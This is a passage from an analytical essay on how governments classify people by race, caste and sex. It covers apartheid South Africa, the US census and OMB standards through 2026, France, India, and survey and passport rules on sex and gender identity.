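South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 sorted everyone into four main groups: Europeans, Asiatics, "natives" (whom officials also called Bantu) and "coloured" people (the official term for people of mixed ancestry). The Group Areas Act of the same year determined where each group could live. The director of the census first assigned people to groups using the 1951 census forms. He could later change an entry he thought was wrong, after notifying the person and giving them a hearing.

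At first, South African officials classified people by appearance and by "general acceptance and repute", which meant whether employers, clergy and neighbours treated the person as white. They did not use descent, which Bowker and Star think was probably because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable black African ancestry. The average case took about twelve minutes. In doubtful cases, officials pushed a pencil into the person's hair to see if it stayed there. They also called barbers as witnesses, and felt earlobes because of a folk belief that Africans had soft ones. Some people had to say whether they ate porridge, or whether they slept on the floor or in a bed.

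Anyone who disagreed with a racial classification had thirty days to object. A board heard the case in secret, and appeals could go as far as the Supreme Court. The average wait was fourteen months. Meanwhile, a child whose family was seeking reclassification as white could not attend a white school, and if she enrolled at a coloured one, the board could use that as evidence against her. Several children took correspondence courses instead.

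About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. In 1968, officials moved 91 people from coloured to white and 136 from Bantu to coloured, all of whom had requested the change. They also moved nine people from white to coloured and 29 from coloured to Bantu, but only four of those 38 had requested it.

Bowker and Star use the word "torque", a twisting force in mechanics, for what happens when a formal classification does not fit the course of someone's life. Their best-known case is Sandra Laing, whose parents were white. In 1966, when she was ten, her boarding school expelled her for being coloured. Once officials had reclassified her, she could legally live with her parents only if they registered her as a servant. Her parents appealed, and after two years the government reclassified her as white, but the parents at white schools still did not want her there. As an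 adult she lived with a black man and applied to change her race again so that they could live together legally.

Other families split up to protect the members who could pass as white. Their darker relatives became known as "window lookers" because they would look into a shop window when they met these family members in the street, to avoid an exchange of greetings. The laws could also contradict each other. A boy with an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area under one Act, then at sixteen receive an African identity card under the other and have to leave home.

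Bowker and Star argue that confusion between two ways of classifying people gave apartheid officials more power. The law assumed that everyone either met a racial definition or did not, but officials mostly judged people by how closely they resembled a typical member of a group, and they could use whichever method suited them. The rules sometimes worked against the government too. David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, became officially white because his neighbours in Durban swore that they accepted him as white. Parliament then amended the law so that people who said they were of a certain descent would be classified accordingly.

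Many of these stories come from newspapers and from the South African Institute of Race Relations, which campaigned for people on the borderline, so they are probably among the most striking. They are a poor guide to who suffered most. The Institute said that the Act had not affected the circumstances of most of the population. A Zulu woman whom officials had classified correctly by their own rules could not stay in a white area for more than 72 hours without permission, and she had no error in her record to appeal. Torque does not describe her situation. Jenkins's idea that a person can be wronged by being made a member of a category fits it much better.

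South Africa repealed the Population Registration Act in 1991. Its census still asks people which population group they belong to, but they now answer for themselves. The government uses the results to measure how much of apartheid's inequality remains.

### Who chose an American's race

In the United States, officials originally decided what race to write down for each person. The 1790 census counted free white males aged sixteen and over, free white males under sixteen, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. The categories changed in nearly every census after that.

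| Census | Main change | Who chose the category |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Separates "black" from "mulatto" | Census taker |
| 1870 | Lists Chinese and American Indian people | Census taker |
| 1890 | Adds "quadroon" and "octoroon", for people with one black grandparent or great-grandparent | Census taker |
| 1930 | Drops "mulatto" and counts anyone with any black ancestry as "Negro"; makes "Mexican" a race | Census taker |
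| 1940 | Counts Mexicans as white again, after protests from Mexico and Mexican Americans | Census taker |
| 1960 | Sends many households a form to fill in | Increasingly, the household |
| 1980 | Asks everyone whether they are of Hispanic origin | The household, in most cases |
| 2000 | Lets people choose more than one race | The household, in most cases |

Under South Africa's rule, a person with one black great-grandparent could be classified as white if her neighbours all accepted her as white, but the 1930 US census instructions required census takers to record her as Negro.

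The change to self-identification affected the numbers as well. The census found about half a million American Indians in 1960 and nearly two million in 1990. Births cannot account for an increase that large, and demographers attribute much of it to people who began to identify as Indian when they could answer for themselves. (Who counts as a member of a tribe is a separate matter, which tribes decide.)

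In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal statistics, issued a common standard, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. It had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate ethnicity, Hispanic, whose members could be of any race. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) states that the directive is meant to make data comparable between agencies. If a school district and the census use the same categories, for example, a civil rights lawyer can compare the share of Black teachers with the share of Black residents. The office said in the directive that the categories were not scientific.

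Before the next revision, in 1997, some Americans marched on Washington to demand that the census let them state more than one race. Many civil rights groups opposed them. Bowker and Star report the fear that Black Americans would lose resources and useful data if people recorded their mixed ancestry, even though racists treated them no better for having it. The government decided against a "multiracial" box and let people tick as many races as they liked. It also gave Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders a category separate from Asians.

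Lefebvre and Darity (2024), in *Data Collection Without Definitions*, find that the directive has done its main job of helping agencies share and compare data. Its critics mostly object to how it defines each category, and Lefebvre and Darity consider removing the definitions. People would then decide for themselves what "White" or "Asian" meant, as most presumably do already, since few look up a federal definition before answering.

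### The multiracial boom of 2020

The 1997 rules left the Census Bureau to decide what to do when someone ticked one box and then wrote something that seemed to belong in another. In 2010 the census recorded 9 million Americans of two or more races, 2.9 per cent of the population. In 2020 it recorded 33.8 million, or 10.2 per cent. Americans had fewer than 40 million babies of all races in those ten years, so births can explain only a small part of the increase. The Bureau had also changed how it asked about race and how it processed the answers:

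1. The 2010 form had no space for people who ticked "White" or "Black" to write anything more. The 2020 form gave each of these boxes a line and asked for the person's origins, with examples such as German or Jamaican.
2. The Bureau recorded more of what people wrote. It captured up to 200 characters instead of 30, and coded up to six origins instead of two.
3. Coding means giving each answer a number from a list, which also places each origin under a race. The list put "Mexican" and other Latin American origins under "Some Other Race".
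4. If an origin belonged to a different race from the box the person had ticked, the Bureau counted the person under both.

A woman who ticked "White" and wrote "Mexican" on the line below counted as multiracial, as white and some other race. In 2010 there was no line under "White", so she would have counted as white only.

The results fit this explanation. The number of people recorded as white and some other race rose from about 1.7 million to 19.3 million, and this rise made up about 70 per cent of the multiracial increase. Among Hispanic people, the number recorded as white alone fell from 26.7 million to 12.6 million, while the number recorded as multiracial rose from 3 million to 20.3 million. Some people may have ticked more than one box themselves, so the coding may not explain all of this change.

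The sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao argued in a 2024 article, *The Multiracial Complication*, that the multiracial boom was largely a statistical illusion. In their view, the Census Bureau had confused people's ancestry with their identity and treated national origins as races. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing, and the rest to demographic change. Both sides therefore attribute much of the increase to changes in method, but they disagree about whether the new figure is more accurate than the old one.

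The Bureau can say that it only stopped ignoring what people wrote. If Suryani had ticked "Black" on the 2020 form and written "Javanese", the Bureau would presumably have counted her as Black and Asian, which is closer to her own description than anything in Florida's file. But she would have written "Javanese" to say where her family came from, and the Bureau would be guessing that she meant it as a race.

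*Multiracial in America*, a 2015 study by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, suggests that this guess is often wrong. Pew asked American adults about their own race and the races of their parents and grandparents. It found that 6.9 per cent had a multiracial background, but only 1.4 per cent had given two or more races for themselves. Of the 6.9 per cent, 61 per cent said they did not consider themselves multiracial. A government measuring ancestry should probably count all of these people, while one measuring identity should count fewer than half of them. The 2020 figure measures neither consistently, because it depends on whether a person happened to fill in the line.

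### The 2024 standard and its reversal

The same mismatch led to the next revision. Many Latinos who did not see themselves in any of the races on the form chose "Some other race", and by 2020 that category was larger than the Black population. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) explains that this made the data too imprecise to be much help in enforcing laws against discrimination.

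In March 2024, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget replaced the two questions with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" Hispanic or Latino became one of seven options, and people could still choose several. Middle Eastern or North African was a new option. The old standard classified people from Egypt or Lebanon as white, whether or not they thought of themselves that way. Agencies also had to collect more detailed answers, such as Lebanese or Haitian, and had until March 2029 to comply.

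Some researchers who don't object to counting race worry that the combined question blurs the difference between race and ethnicity and undercounts Afro-Latinos. A Black Dominican who answers separate questions on race and ethnicity will be counted as both Black and Hispanic, but if he answers a single question and ticks only "Hispanic or Latino", he will be left out of the Black total.

Conservatives objected for other reasons. The authors of Project 2025, a policy plan published by the Heritage Foundation, wanted a new administration to review the changes in case they had skewed the data in favour of progressive causes. After President Trump returned to office, the standard began to slip:

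- In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies until March 2026 to publish their plans for adopting the standard, and until September 2029 to comply.
- In December 2025 the Census Bureau still intended to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its large yearly sample survey, as The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on Puerto Rico Community Survey and ACS Revisions* (2025) records.
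- On 27 March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) extended the deadline for the plans by another year, to March 2027.
- On 11 May 2026 the Bureau wrote in a supporting document that the survey would keep the 1997 categories, and gave the extension as its reason.

The Bureau's reason is weak, because the extension gave agencies more time without requiring them to wait, and the Bureau had been testing the question for about a decade. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the Bureau had confirmed the original plan as recently as April. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee behind the 2024 standard, saw no explanation except the administration's priorities. The Bureau did not respond to the reporter's questions.

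Two weeks later the Center for Renewing America, a think tank, published a paper opposing the standard. Its founder, Russell Vought, now directs the Office of Management and Budget. The paper described the categories as the foundation of "state-sanctioned racism", on the grounds that officials cannot set racial targets or draw districts by race until they have sorted people into races. Neither the think tank nor the Office would say whether the paper reflected official thinking.

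On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census, starting with the 2030 count. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) would also exclude most non-citizens without a green card from the totals that determine each state's seats in Congress. The two proposals are legally separate, and the Bureau says that each stands on its own merits. Another part of the rule would bar questions about sexual orientation.

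In early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal. The comment period had closed on 2 November, after an extension, with 149,928 comments, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). Contreras cites an analysis of the first 52,424 comments the government published, which found that 86 per cent opposed the proposal as a whole. People who comment on federal rules are not a representative sample of the public, and campaigners on one side had urged their supporters to write. Forty-five House Republicans supported the proposal, while six former directors of the Bureau, who had served presidents of both parties, opposed it. By 1 April 2027 the Bureau has to tell Congress which topics the census will cover, and Congress has the final say.

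### The case for a colour-blind census

The idea of a colour-blind state is much older than this dispute. In 1896 the Supreme Court upheld racially segregated railway carriages, and Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented with the words "Our Constitution is color-blind". People who hold this view today think that a government should deal with citizens as individuals, and that racial categories in official records work against this even when the officials mean well. The Bureau makes a narrower argument about the census:

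1. The only purpose the Constitution gives the census is to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states.
2. A person's race makes no difference to that, because everyone counts as one.
3. Questions about "immaterial personal characteristics" can distort the count, and a shorter form should encourage more people to reply.
4. The census should therefore leave race out, and the government can get what it needs from government records and other surveys.

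The second premise is true today, though it was not in 1790, when the Constitution counted a slave as three-fifths of a person. But the first premise is not enough to support the Bureau's argument, because a census can have one constitutional purpose and still serve others that Congress gives it. The Bureau bases its rules about where people live on the 1790 census law, which also required officials to count white boys separately from white men and free white people separately from other free people. None of those distinctions affected any state's seats. In 2019 the Supreme Court relied on this long practice when it held that the Constitution allows the census to ask about citizenship. That precedent allows the government to ask about race but does not require it to, so it does not settle whether the census should.

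The third premise is about how people respond to a form, and the rest of the proposal fits poorly with it because the Bureau also asked for comments on a question about immigration status. In Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change* (2026), 26 senators, one of them a Republican, cite the Bureau's own finding before 2020 that even a simpler question about citizenship would lower the response from both citizens and non-citizens. Someone who supports only the part about race can reply that this objection applies to a different question, but they would still need evidence that the race question itself discourages people from responding or makes the count less accurate in some other way.

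The fourth premise matters most here, because dropping the question would not stop the government from assigning races. Contreras reports that the Bureau already combines government files to determine people's race when it works with administrative data. The Bureau has not said whether it would use that method in place of people's own answers in 2030. If it did, Suryani's race in the national statistics would come from whichever file the Bureau consulted. The census would still assign her a race without asking her, so a consistent supporter of the colour-blind view should object as strongly as a civil rights group does.

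The broader argument against collecting race data, which does not depend on the Constitution, is that a later government can use the data for a purpose other than the original one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that federal race data have been used to give or deny benefits to individual Americans because of their race. The best historical evidence for the danger is from 1942, when the Census Bureau gave the army tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in each neighbourhood, and the army used the tables to plan their removal to camps.

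Defenders of collecting race data usually distinguish it from using race to decide how people are treated. The National Health Law Program (2023) argues that American courts examine the use of race to decide what a person gets very strictly, but that collecting demographic data is a different matter. This is sound as a point of law, but the data can still be misused, as when the army used census tables in 1942 to help remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The distinction does suggest keeping the question but restricting who can see the data and what they can do with it.

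### The case for counting race

Supporters of the race question usually argue that Americans still treat one another differently because of race and that, as with lenders and hospitals, nobody can check for unequal treatment without data on race. Most defenders of a colour-blind state accept the first claim, and some of them regard preferences for minorities as an example. An opponent can answer that the law should punish what a particular landlord or employer did, and that a difference between groups does not prove that anyone discriminated. That is right, but the figures are still useful if interpreted carefully.

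The argument also assumes that some laws cannot work without local figures. To show under the Voting Rights Act that a map of electoral districts dilutes a minority's votes, lawyers need to know where its members live, down to small areas. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, told the Bureau that reliable census data are critical to its voting rights cases. This part of the argument has lost some force because the Supreme Court weakened the Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*. People who welcomed that ruling may see no reason to keep collecting evidence for such cases, while those who think it was wrong will want the collection to continue so that the data exist if Congress restores the law.

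The last premise is that only the census can supply these figures. The Bureau replies that the American Community Survey would still ask about race. But the survey reaches about 3.5 million addresses a year, so its estimates for small places combine five years of answers and have wide margins of error. The Bureau also adjusts the survey to match population totals that start from the census. The senators quote a filing in which the Bureau concedes that the rule "deteriorates the accuracy" of figures such as cancer, poverty and unemployment rates. So the survey could not fully replace the census, but it would probably be good enough for national comparisons between large groups.

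In 2003, Californians voted on Proposition 54, sponsored by Ward Connerly, which would have barred the state from classifying people by race in most of its work, with an exception for medical research. Nearly 64 per cent voted against it. Doctors and public health groups had campaigned hard against the measure, arguing that the exception was too narrow, so the result is better evidence of voters' views on health data than of their views on colour-blindness as a principle.

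Supporters and opponents of recording race could agree on many of the facts and still disagree, because they fear different things. Opponents fear a government that knows its citizens' races and acts on them. Supporters fear that, without records, landlords, employers and officials will go on acting on race while nobody can prove it. Evidence from countries that record race and countries that don't could show which danger is greater.

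### France and India

France comes closest to the colour-blind ideal. Its constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. A 1978 law forbids processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions for purposes such as approved research. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective facts but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Many French people also remember that in 1940 the police in occupied Paris compiled a card index of Jews, which they later used to arrest them.

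The French census does ask for nationality and country of birth, and since 2025 it has included an optional question about where a person's parents were born. Researchers use these answers to compare the children of Algerian immigrants with other French people. But this method cannot trace a family's origins beyond a generation or two. A Black woman whose grandparents moved to Paris from Senegal will look the same in the data as a white woman whose grandparents came from Brittany, though a policeman or an employer may well treat them differently.

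Because France does not record race, researchers who wanted to know whether the Paris police stopped people by race had to classify people themselves. In a study published in 2009, observers at busy stations such as the Gare du Nord recorded the apparent race of the people the police stopped and of everyone else who walked past. Black people were about six times as likely as white people to be stopped, and people who looked Arab were more than seven times as likely. Ascribing race by appearance was the right method here because the police also go by appearance. The study shows that race can matter greatly in a country that does not record it. It does not show that recording race would have helped, since the United States has counted race for more than two centuries and has similar arguments about its police.

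Caste in India is a hereditary rank that has traditionally governed whom people marry and what work they do. The last census to count every caste was in 1931, under British rule. After independence the government counted only the Scheduled Castes, at the bottom of the caste order, and the Scheduled Tribes, outside it, because it thought a full count would keep caste alive. But it also reserved 27 per cent of central government jobs for "Other Backward Classes", a large group of lower castes ranked above the Scheduled Castes. The commission that recommended the quota had no recent count of this group, so it estimated its share of the population, 52 per cent, from the 1931 figures.

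In April 2025 the Indian government announced that the next census would count caste, four years after telling the Supreme Court that it would not. Opposition parties had campaigned for a count, and the state of Bihar had carried out its own survey in 2023, which put the backward classes at 63 per cent of its population. Supporters argue, much as American civil rights groups do, that a government cannot share out jobs fairly without knowing how many people are in each group. Opponents say that a count will harden caste loyalties and encourage every group to demand a quota in proportion to its size. Bihar's experience gives them some support. Within weeks of the survey, the state raised its quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes from 50 to 65 per cent, and a court struck down the increase the next year.

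India's 1931 census listed 4,147 castes. In 2011 a separate government survey let people state their caste in their own words and received about 4.6 million different names. People had given clans, surnames, sub-castes and many spellings of the same word, and the government never published the caste figures. For the new count, planned for early 2027 in most of the country, officials will have to decide which names mean the same caste. A family whose caste name is filed under a larger, better-off group could lose its claim to a reserved job.

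## Sex and gender in forms, documents and statistics

Unlike India's millions of caste names, the options in a box for sex or gender are two or three familiar words, but the person who ticks one, the clerk who reads it and the analyst who counts it may each take it to mean something different. The gender box on Florida's form gave Suryani no trouble because her answer was the same under every possible meaning.

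### What the box might be asking

Daniel, a hypothetical transgender man, is harder to classify. His birth certificate lists him as female, but he has changed his driving licence to male, he thinks of himself as a man, and strangers see him as one.

| What a box might record | Who settles it | Daniel's entry | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | A doctor or midwife | F | A cervical screening programme |
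| Legal sex | Whichever authority issues the document | M on his licence, F on his birth certificate | A clerk checking one document against another |
| Gender identity | Daniel | M | A researcher studying how transgender people fare |
| Perceived gender | Whoever is looking at him | M | A lawyer asking whether an employer prefers men |

A box marked "Sex" or "Gender" with the options M and F could refer to any of these, and Daniel could honestly tick either letter.

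The US National Academies' report *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) calls sex recorded at birth a rough proxy for anatomy, hormones and chromosomes. Some people have intersex variations, which are bodily traits that do not fit the usual definitions of male or female, but American doctors normally still record them as one or the other. If a clinic needs to know whether Daniel has a cervix, asking him which organs he has is more reliable than checking any of the four entries.

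### Asking two questions

The panel recommended that the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, ask a pair of questions:

1. "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?" The answers are female and male.
2. "What is your current gender?" The answers are female, male, transgender and "I use a different term", with a space to write it. Native American respondents can also choose Two-Spirit, a term some of them use for their gender.

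Analysts compare the two answers. Daniel would answer female and then male, so they would count him as a transgender man even if, like many people who answer this way, he never calls himself transgender. In the 2016 National Crime Victimization Survey, about half of the people counted as transgender had ticked male or female for their gender, and were identified only because they had given a different answer to the first question.

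Single questions did worse than pairs of questions. "Are you male, female, or transgender?" misses transgender men who tick "male". One clinic found nearly twice as many transgender men and women when it switched to two questions. "Do you consider yourself transgender?" also misses some people. When researchers asked it online, it gave a much higher figure than interviewers had found, probably because some people misunderstood it.

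Survey managers worried that the two questions would offend people or make them abandon the questionnaire. In national surveys, only about 1 per cent of respondents skipped either question, roughly a tenth of the share who refuse to give their income. In a trial at clinics in the Midwest, 3 per cent of middle-aged and older patients were uncomfortable with questions about gender identity and sexual orientation, the same share as for other questions.

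The panel admitted to some flaws. A transgender woman may regard herself as both female and transgender, but the second question allows her only one answer. Some transgender people also found it disrespectful to be asked about their birth certificate first, though others might take the question as a check on their honesty if it came second.

### When mistakes outnumber the group

Asking two questions reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them, and even a few mistakes can greatly distort the count of a small group. Suppose a survey reaches 100,000 adults, of whom 500 are transgender. If nine in ten transgender people answer as intended, 450 are counted correctly. If one in 200 of the other adults ticks the wrong box and is counted as transgender, that adds about 498 people. The total is 948, nearly double the true number, and more than half of the people counted are not transgender.

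The mistakes also distort the survey's results for the group recorded as transgender, as they did in Gullickson's invented population. If 15 per cent of transgender people and 5 per cent of everyone else are unemployed, this mixed group will have a rate of just under 10 per cent, so about half the gap disappears. The 50 transgender people who were missed make no visible difference to the rate for the other group, which has 99,000 people in it.

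American figures are close to this example. The National Academies report that 99.4 per cent of people gave the same sex at birth in both the 2018 and 2020 General Social Surveys, a higher rate of agreement than surveys get for race or religion. But sex recorded at birth hardly ever changes, so most of the remaining 0.6 per cent must have answered wrongly, or had their answer entered wrongly, in one of the two years. That suggests an error rate of about 0.3 per cent each time. The survey classed 0.5 per cent of people as transgender in 2018 and 0.7 per cent in 2020, so a good part of that group could have been misclassified.

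Some surveys therefore add a third question that repeats the two answers and asks whether they are correct. If it caught four in five of the mistaken ticks in the example, about 100 would remain among 550 people. The panel suggested using this question in automated surveys, but noted that surveys usually ask it only when the two answers differ, which burdens transgender people and misses mistakes in the other direction.

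The 2021 census of England and Wales asked people their sex and, in a later question, whether the gender they identified with was "the same as your sex registered at birth". About 262,000 people, or 0.5 per cent, said no. The sociologist Michael Biggs pointed out that the share was highest in places such as Newham and Brent, London boroughs where many people speak English as a second language, and that people who spoke English poorly were several times as likely to answer no. The Office for National Statistics accepted that some respondents had probably misread the question, and in 2024 it gave up the figures' status as accredited statistics. In its earlier tests, 5 per cent of people skipped a question that used the word "transgender" and 1 per cent skipped one that did not, but the second wording was apparently easier to misread.

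### What Facebook stored

A form can also collect one thing and store another. In February 2014 Facebook let American users describe their gender with more than fifty terms, including "agender", "genderqueer" and "trans man". Rena Bivens, a communication scholar at Carleton University in Canada, studied how the company's software had handled gender over its first ten years, in *The Gender Binary Will Not Be Deprogrammed*. She found that the new terms changed the profile page much more than the records behind it:

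1. A new user still had to choose male or female to open an account.
2. Afterwards she could replace that answer on her profile with one or more of the new terms, and choose whether Facebook should refer to her as "he", "she" or "they".
3. The software reduced her choice to one of three values, for female, male or undefined, much as it had in 2004. The pronoun determined which.
4. Advertisers could aim at men, at women or at everyone.

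Friends of a genderqueer user who chose "she" would see her as genderqueer, but advertisers would see her as female. Facebook did not tell users that it converted their gender in this way. Bivens concluded that the company let users appear as something other than male or female while keeping those two categories for paying advertisers.

Facebook could have stored "undefined" for everyone who chose a new gender term instead of sorting them back into male and female. Its possible defence is that nobody would be safer if advertisers could pick out the transgender men in a town, but storing "undefined" would have prevented that too.

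### Executive Order 14168

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order defining "sex" for the American government. *Executive Order 14168* (2025), published in the Federal Register, argues that treating gender identity as equivalent to sex lets men into shelters and other spaces meant for women, and that federal policy should rest on biological fact. It recognises two sexes, which it treats as unchangeable, and defines a female as a person who belongs, "at conception", to "the sex that produces the large reproductive cell". Under the order, federal forms that require a person's sex must offer male and female, and must not ask about gender identity.

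The order defines sex but leaves agencies to decide how to measure it. Nobody records a person's sex at conception, so forms still have to rely on what people say or what their documents show.

Bouton and Redfield (2026) of the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared government questionnaires and paperwork from before and after the order in *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*. They found that about 360 collections had removed at least one question or answer within a year, and 338 of these had removed gender identity. At least 60 dropped sexual orientation, which the order does not tell agencies to do.

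The changes were quick mainly because of the procedure. Changing a federal form normally requires a notice in the Federal Register and a public comment period. In February 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that they could replace the word "gender" with "sex" without its approval if the answer options stayed the same. To remove an answer option, or one of two questions about sex and gender, they usually needed its approval but no public comment. Agencies made 300 of the changes this way and only 34 through a public notice.

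Earlier guidance had reserved that route for insignificant changes. Whether deleting a question about gender identity is insignificant depends on whether the question collects anything that a question about sex does not. This is the point in dispute, and the government assumed an answer by using that route.

In the total of 360, a national survey counts the same as the paperwork of a single programme, and 219 of the collections evaluated or monitored particular programmes. The total also includes questions that agencies had only tested or planned. But Bouton and Redfield left out forms where only the word "gender" had changed, and they expect to find more removals.

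The national surveys matter most, because few others reach enough transgender people to support conclusions about them. *Trump Administration Actions to Curb Data Collection*, by the American health policy organisation KFF, describes a survey of people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. The survey's first year of gender identity data included too few transgender people for a reliable estimate. Researchers would usually combine several years of data, but the survey will collect no more on gender identity. Medina, who works for an advocacy group that wants the questions back, recounts in *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau* that the Bureau also stopped its research into adding gender identity to the American Community Survey.

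Some of the changes also made the data on sex worse. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health used to ask what sex people were assigned on their original birth certificate. It now asks, "Are you male or female?" The old question had only one truthful answer for Daniel, but he may well answer "male" to the new one. The survey no longer records his gender identity and, quite possibly, no longer records his sex as the order defines it.

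In March 2025 the crime survey stopped asking victims whether the offender had targeted them because of their gender identity. It restored the question by May because federal hate crime law covers gender identity and the government has to report on such crimes.

### Passports

The order also applied to passports. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Orr* (2025) sets out the earlier rules. From 1992, transgender Americans could change the sex marker on their passports with evidence of surgery. From 2010 a doctor's certificate of treatment was enough, and from 2021 applicants could choose the marker themselves, with X available from 2022. Two days after the order, the State Department went back to printing sex at birth on all new passports. Existing passports stay valid until they expire, so for some years an F on an American passport may reflect either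 the holder's sex at birth or a change made under the earlier rules.

Several transgender and nonbinary people sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the policy for them and later for most others in their position. On 6 November 2025 the Supreme Court let the government enforce it while the case continued. The majority thought the government would probably win. It compared sex at birth to country of birth, and wrote that in both cases the government is "merely attesting to a historical fact".

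The comparison between sex and place of birth is weaker than it looks. An American passport lists place of birth and nationality in separate fields because one is about the past and the other about the present. If a woman born in Jamaica becomes American, her passport lists her nationality as American. The passport has only one field for sex, and that field is not labelled "at birth".

Jackson argued that a passport exists to identify its bearer, so the useful fact is how the person lives now. Dorf on Law's *SCOTUS Echoes Plessy v Ferguson in Greenlighting Trump's Transphobic Passport Policy* (2025), a post on a law blog, adds that a mismatch between passport and bearer distracts screeners from real impostors. Two plaintiffs said airport staff had accused them of carrying fake documents, and another said staff had searched her body to confirm her sex. The government answered that self-chosen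 identity is not a meaningful basis for identification, and that it should not have to misstate a citizen's sex to other countries.

A border officer compares the marker with the face in front of him, so he is using perceived gender. For Daniel, only M matches. The old policy suited this check better than the new one, but imperfectly, since a person may choose a marker that does not match how others see her, and the officer cannot tell from an X what to expect. Jackson also wondered why passports need a sex marker at all if the government thinks gender identity cannot identify anyone. International passport standards require the field, though they accept X.

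The policy is in force, but the courts have not yet decided whether it is lawful. In *Orr v. Trump* (2026), the First Circuit appeals court dismissed the government's appeal in June because both sides wanted the earlier order lifted. The plaintiffs had given up asking for temporary protection so that their main case could resume. In September, the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represents them, said on its *Orr v. Trump* page that collecting evidence would take until at least spring 2027.

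### Britain

Britain's Gender Recognition Act 2004 lets a transgender person who meets certain conditions change their legal sex by obtaining a certificate, and with it a new birth certificate. In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the certificate also changed the person's sex under the Equality Act 2010, the main British law against discrimination. The case arose from a Scottish law meant to put more women on public boards.

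The UK Supreme Court held in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means sex at birth, as the barristers' chambers Doughty Street explains in *Supreme Court rules on the definition of ‘sex’ under the Equality Act* (2025). The Act still protects transgender people under a separate heading, gender reassignment. A transgender woman can also claim sex discrimination if someone treats her badly because they perceive her as a woman.

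The same woman can therefore be female on her birth certificate, male under the Equality Act, and protected as a woman because of how an employer perceived her. The ruling makes "legal sex" a poor label for a box on a British form, because a person may have more than one. The court was interpreting one statute, however, and did not say what forms should ask.

A month earlier the UK government had published a review of the forms themselves, the *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (2025). A Conservative minister had commissioned it from Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Widespread loss’ of sex data in gender question confusion*, Sullivan found that "gender" began to replace "sex" on questionnaires from the 1990s, that publications rarely specified which was meant, and that researchers lost data as a result.

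Sullivan wanted public bodies to ask about sex and gender separately, and to collect sex by default. The American panel wanted gender collected by default, and advised against ever asking about sex at birth without also asking about gender. They agree that one question cannot record both, but disagree about which to ask when a form has room for only one.

According to BBC News' *Public data should not conflate sex and gender, review says*, Sullivan also recommended that police stop changing the sex marker on their national computer, and that the health service stop issuing new patient numbers and changed markers. The review's concern was that officers might release a suspect before finding offences under an old name. This danger is real, but it comes from failing to connect old and new records, and a permanent number would connect them even if the marker changed. The same reasoning supports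 Sullivan's objection to new patient numbers, which can break the link to someone's medical history.

Reactions to the Sullivan Review were divided. Personnel Today quotes a supporter who thought officials had corrupted the data to please the campaign group Stonewall, and Keyne Walker of TransActual, a transgender campaign group, who predicted that the recommendations would make the data far less reliable. Walker has a point if transgender people skip questions they do not trust or answer them untruthfully, which a trial could measure. In *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations*, published by the University of Glasgow in February 2026, researchers warned that adopting the review widely could erode academic freedom and transgender people's rights. Government statisticians have been developing their own common standard and have consulted the departments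 that collect the data.

### India

In 2014, India's Supreme Court held in *National Legal Services Authority v. Union of India* that transgender people have the right to decide whether they are male, female or a third gender, and that the state must legally recognise their decision. It called any insistence on surgery illegal. It also told governments to treat transgender people as a disadvantaged class entitled to reserved places in education and public jobs.

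The Act Parliament passed in 2019 recognised a right to a "self-perceived" gender identity, but people needed a certificate to use it. A district magistrate would certify an applicant as transgender, but certification as male or female required surgery and a hospital's confirmation of it. A transgender woman who had not had surgery could therefore appear in official papers as transgender but not as female, although the court had said that this was her decision.

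A government that reserves jobs for a group has some reason to check claims of membership, which could justify the first certificate. That reason hardly explains the second certificate, because a person who moved from "transgender" to "female" would be leaving the group eligible for those jobs.

### Recording sex only

The Trump administration and some feminists who disagree with it on most other issues want forms to record only sex. They argue that sex affects illness, pregnancy and the risk of violence, that laws protecting women depend on it, and that other people can verify a person's sex but not their gender identity.

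Their best statistical argument is again about small groups, whose figures can change greatly when a few people are added. Suppose courts convict 5,000 men and 100 women of some violent offence in a year. If 1 per cent of the men identify as women and the police record them that way, the recorded number of women rises from 100 to 150. A reader would conclude that violence by women had gone up by half.

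This is a good reason to record sex accurately, but not a reason to never ask about identity as well. The two-step question already begins with sex at birth, and American agencies removed that wording from the drug survey along with the identity question. Defenders of the order argue that asking about gender identity treats a false idea as true, but a government can ask about religion without endorsing any. If only sex is recorded, nobody can check whether transgender people suffer more crime or lose more jobs, even where the law protects them from both.

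### Recording identity only

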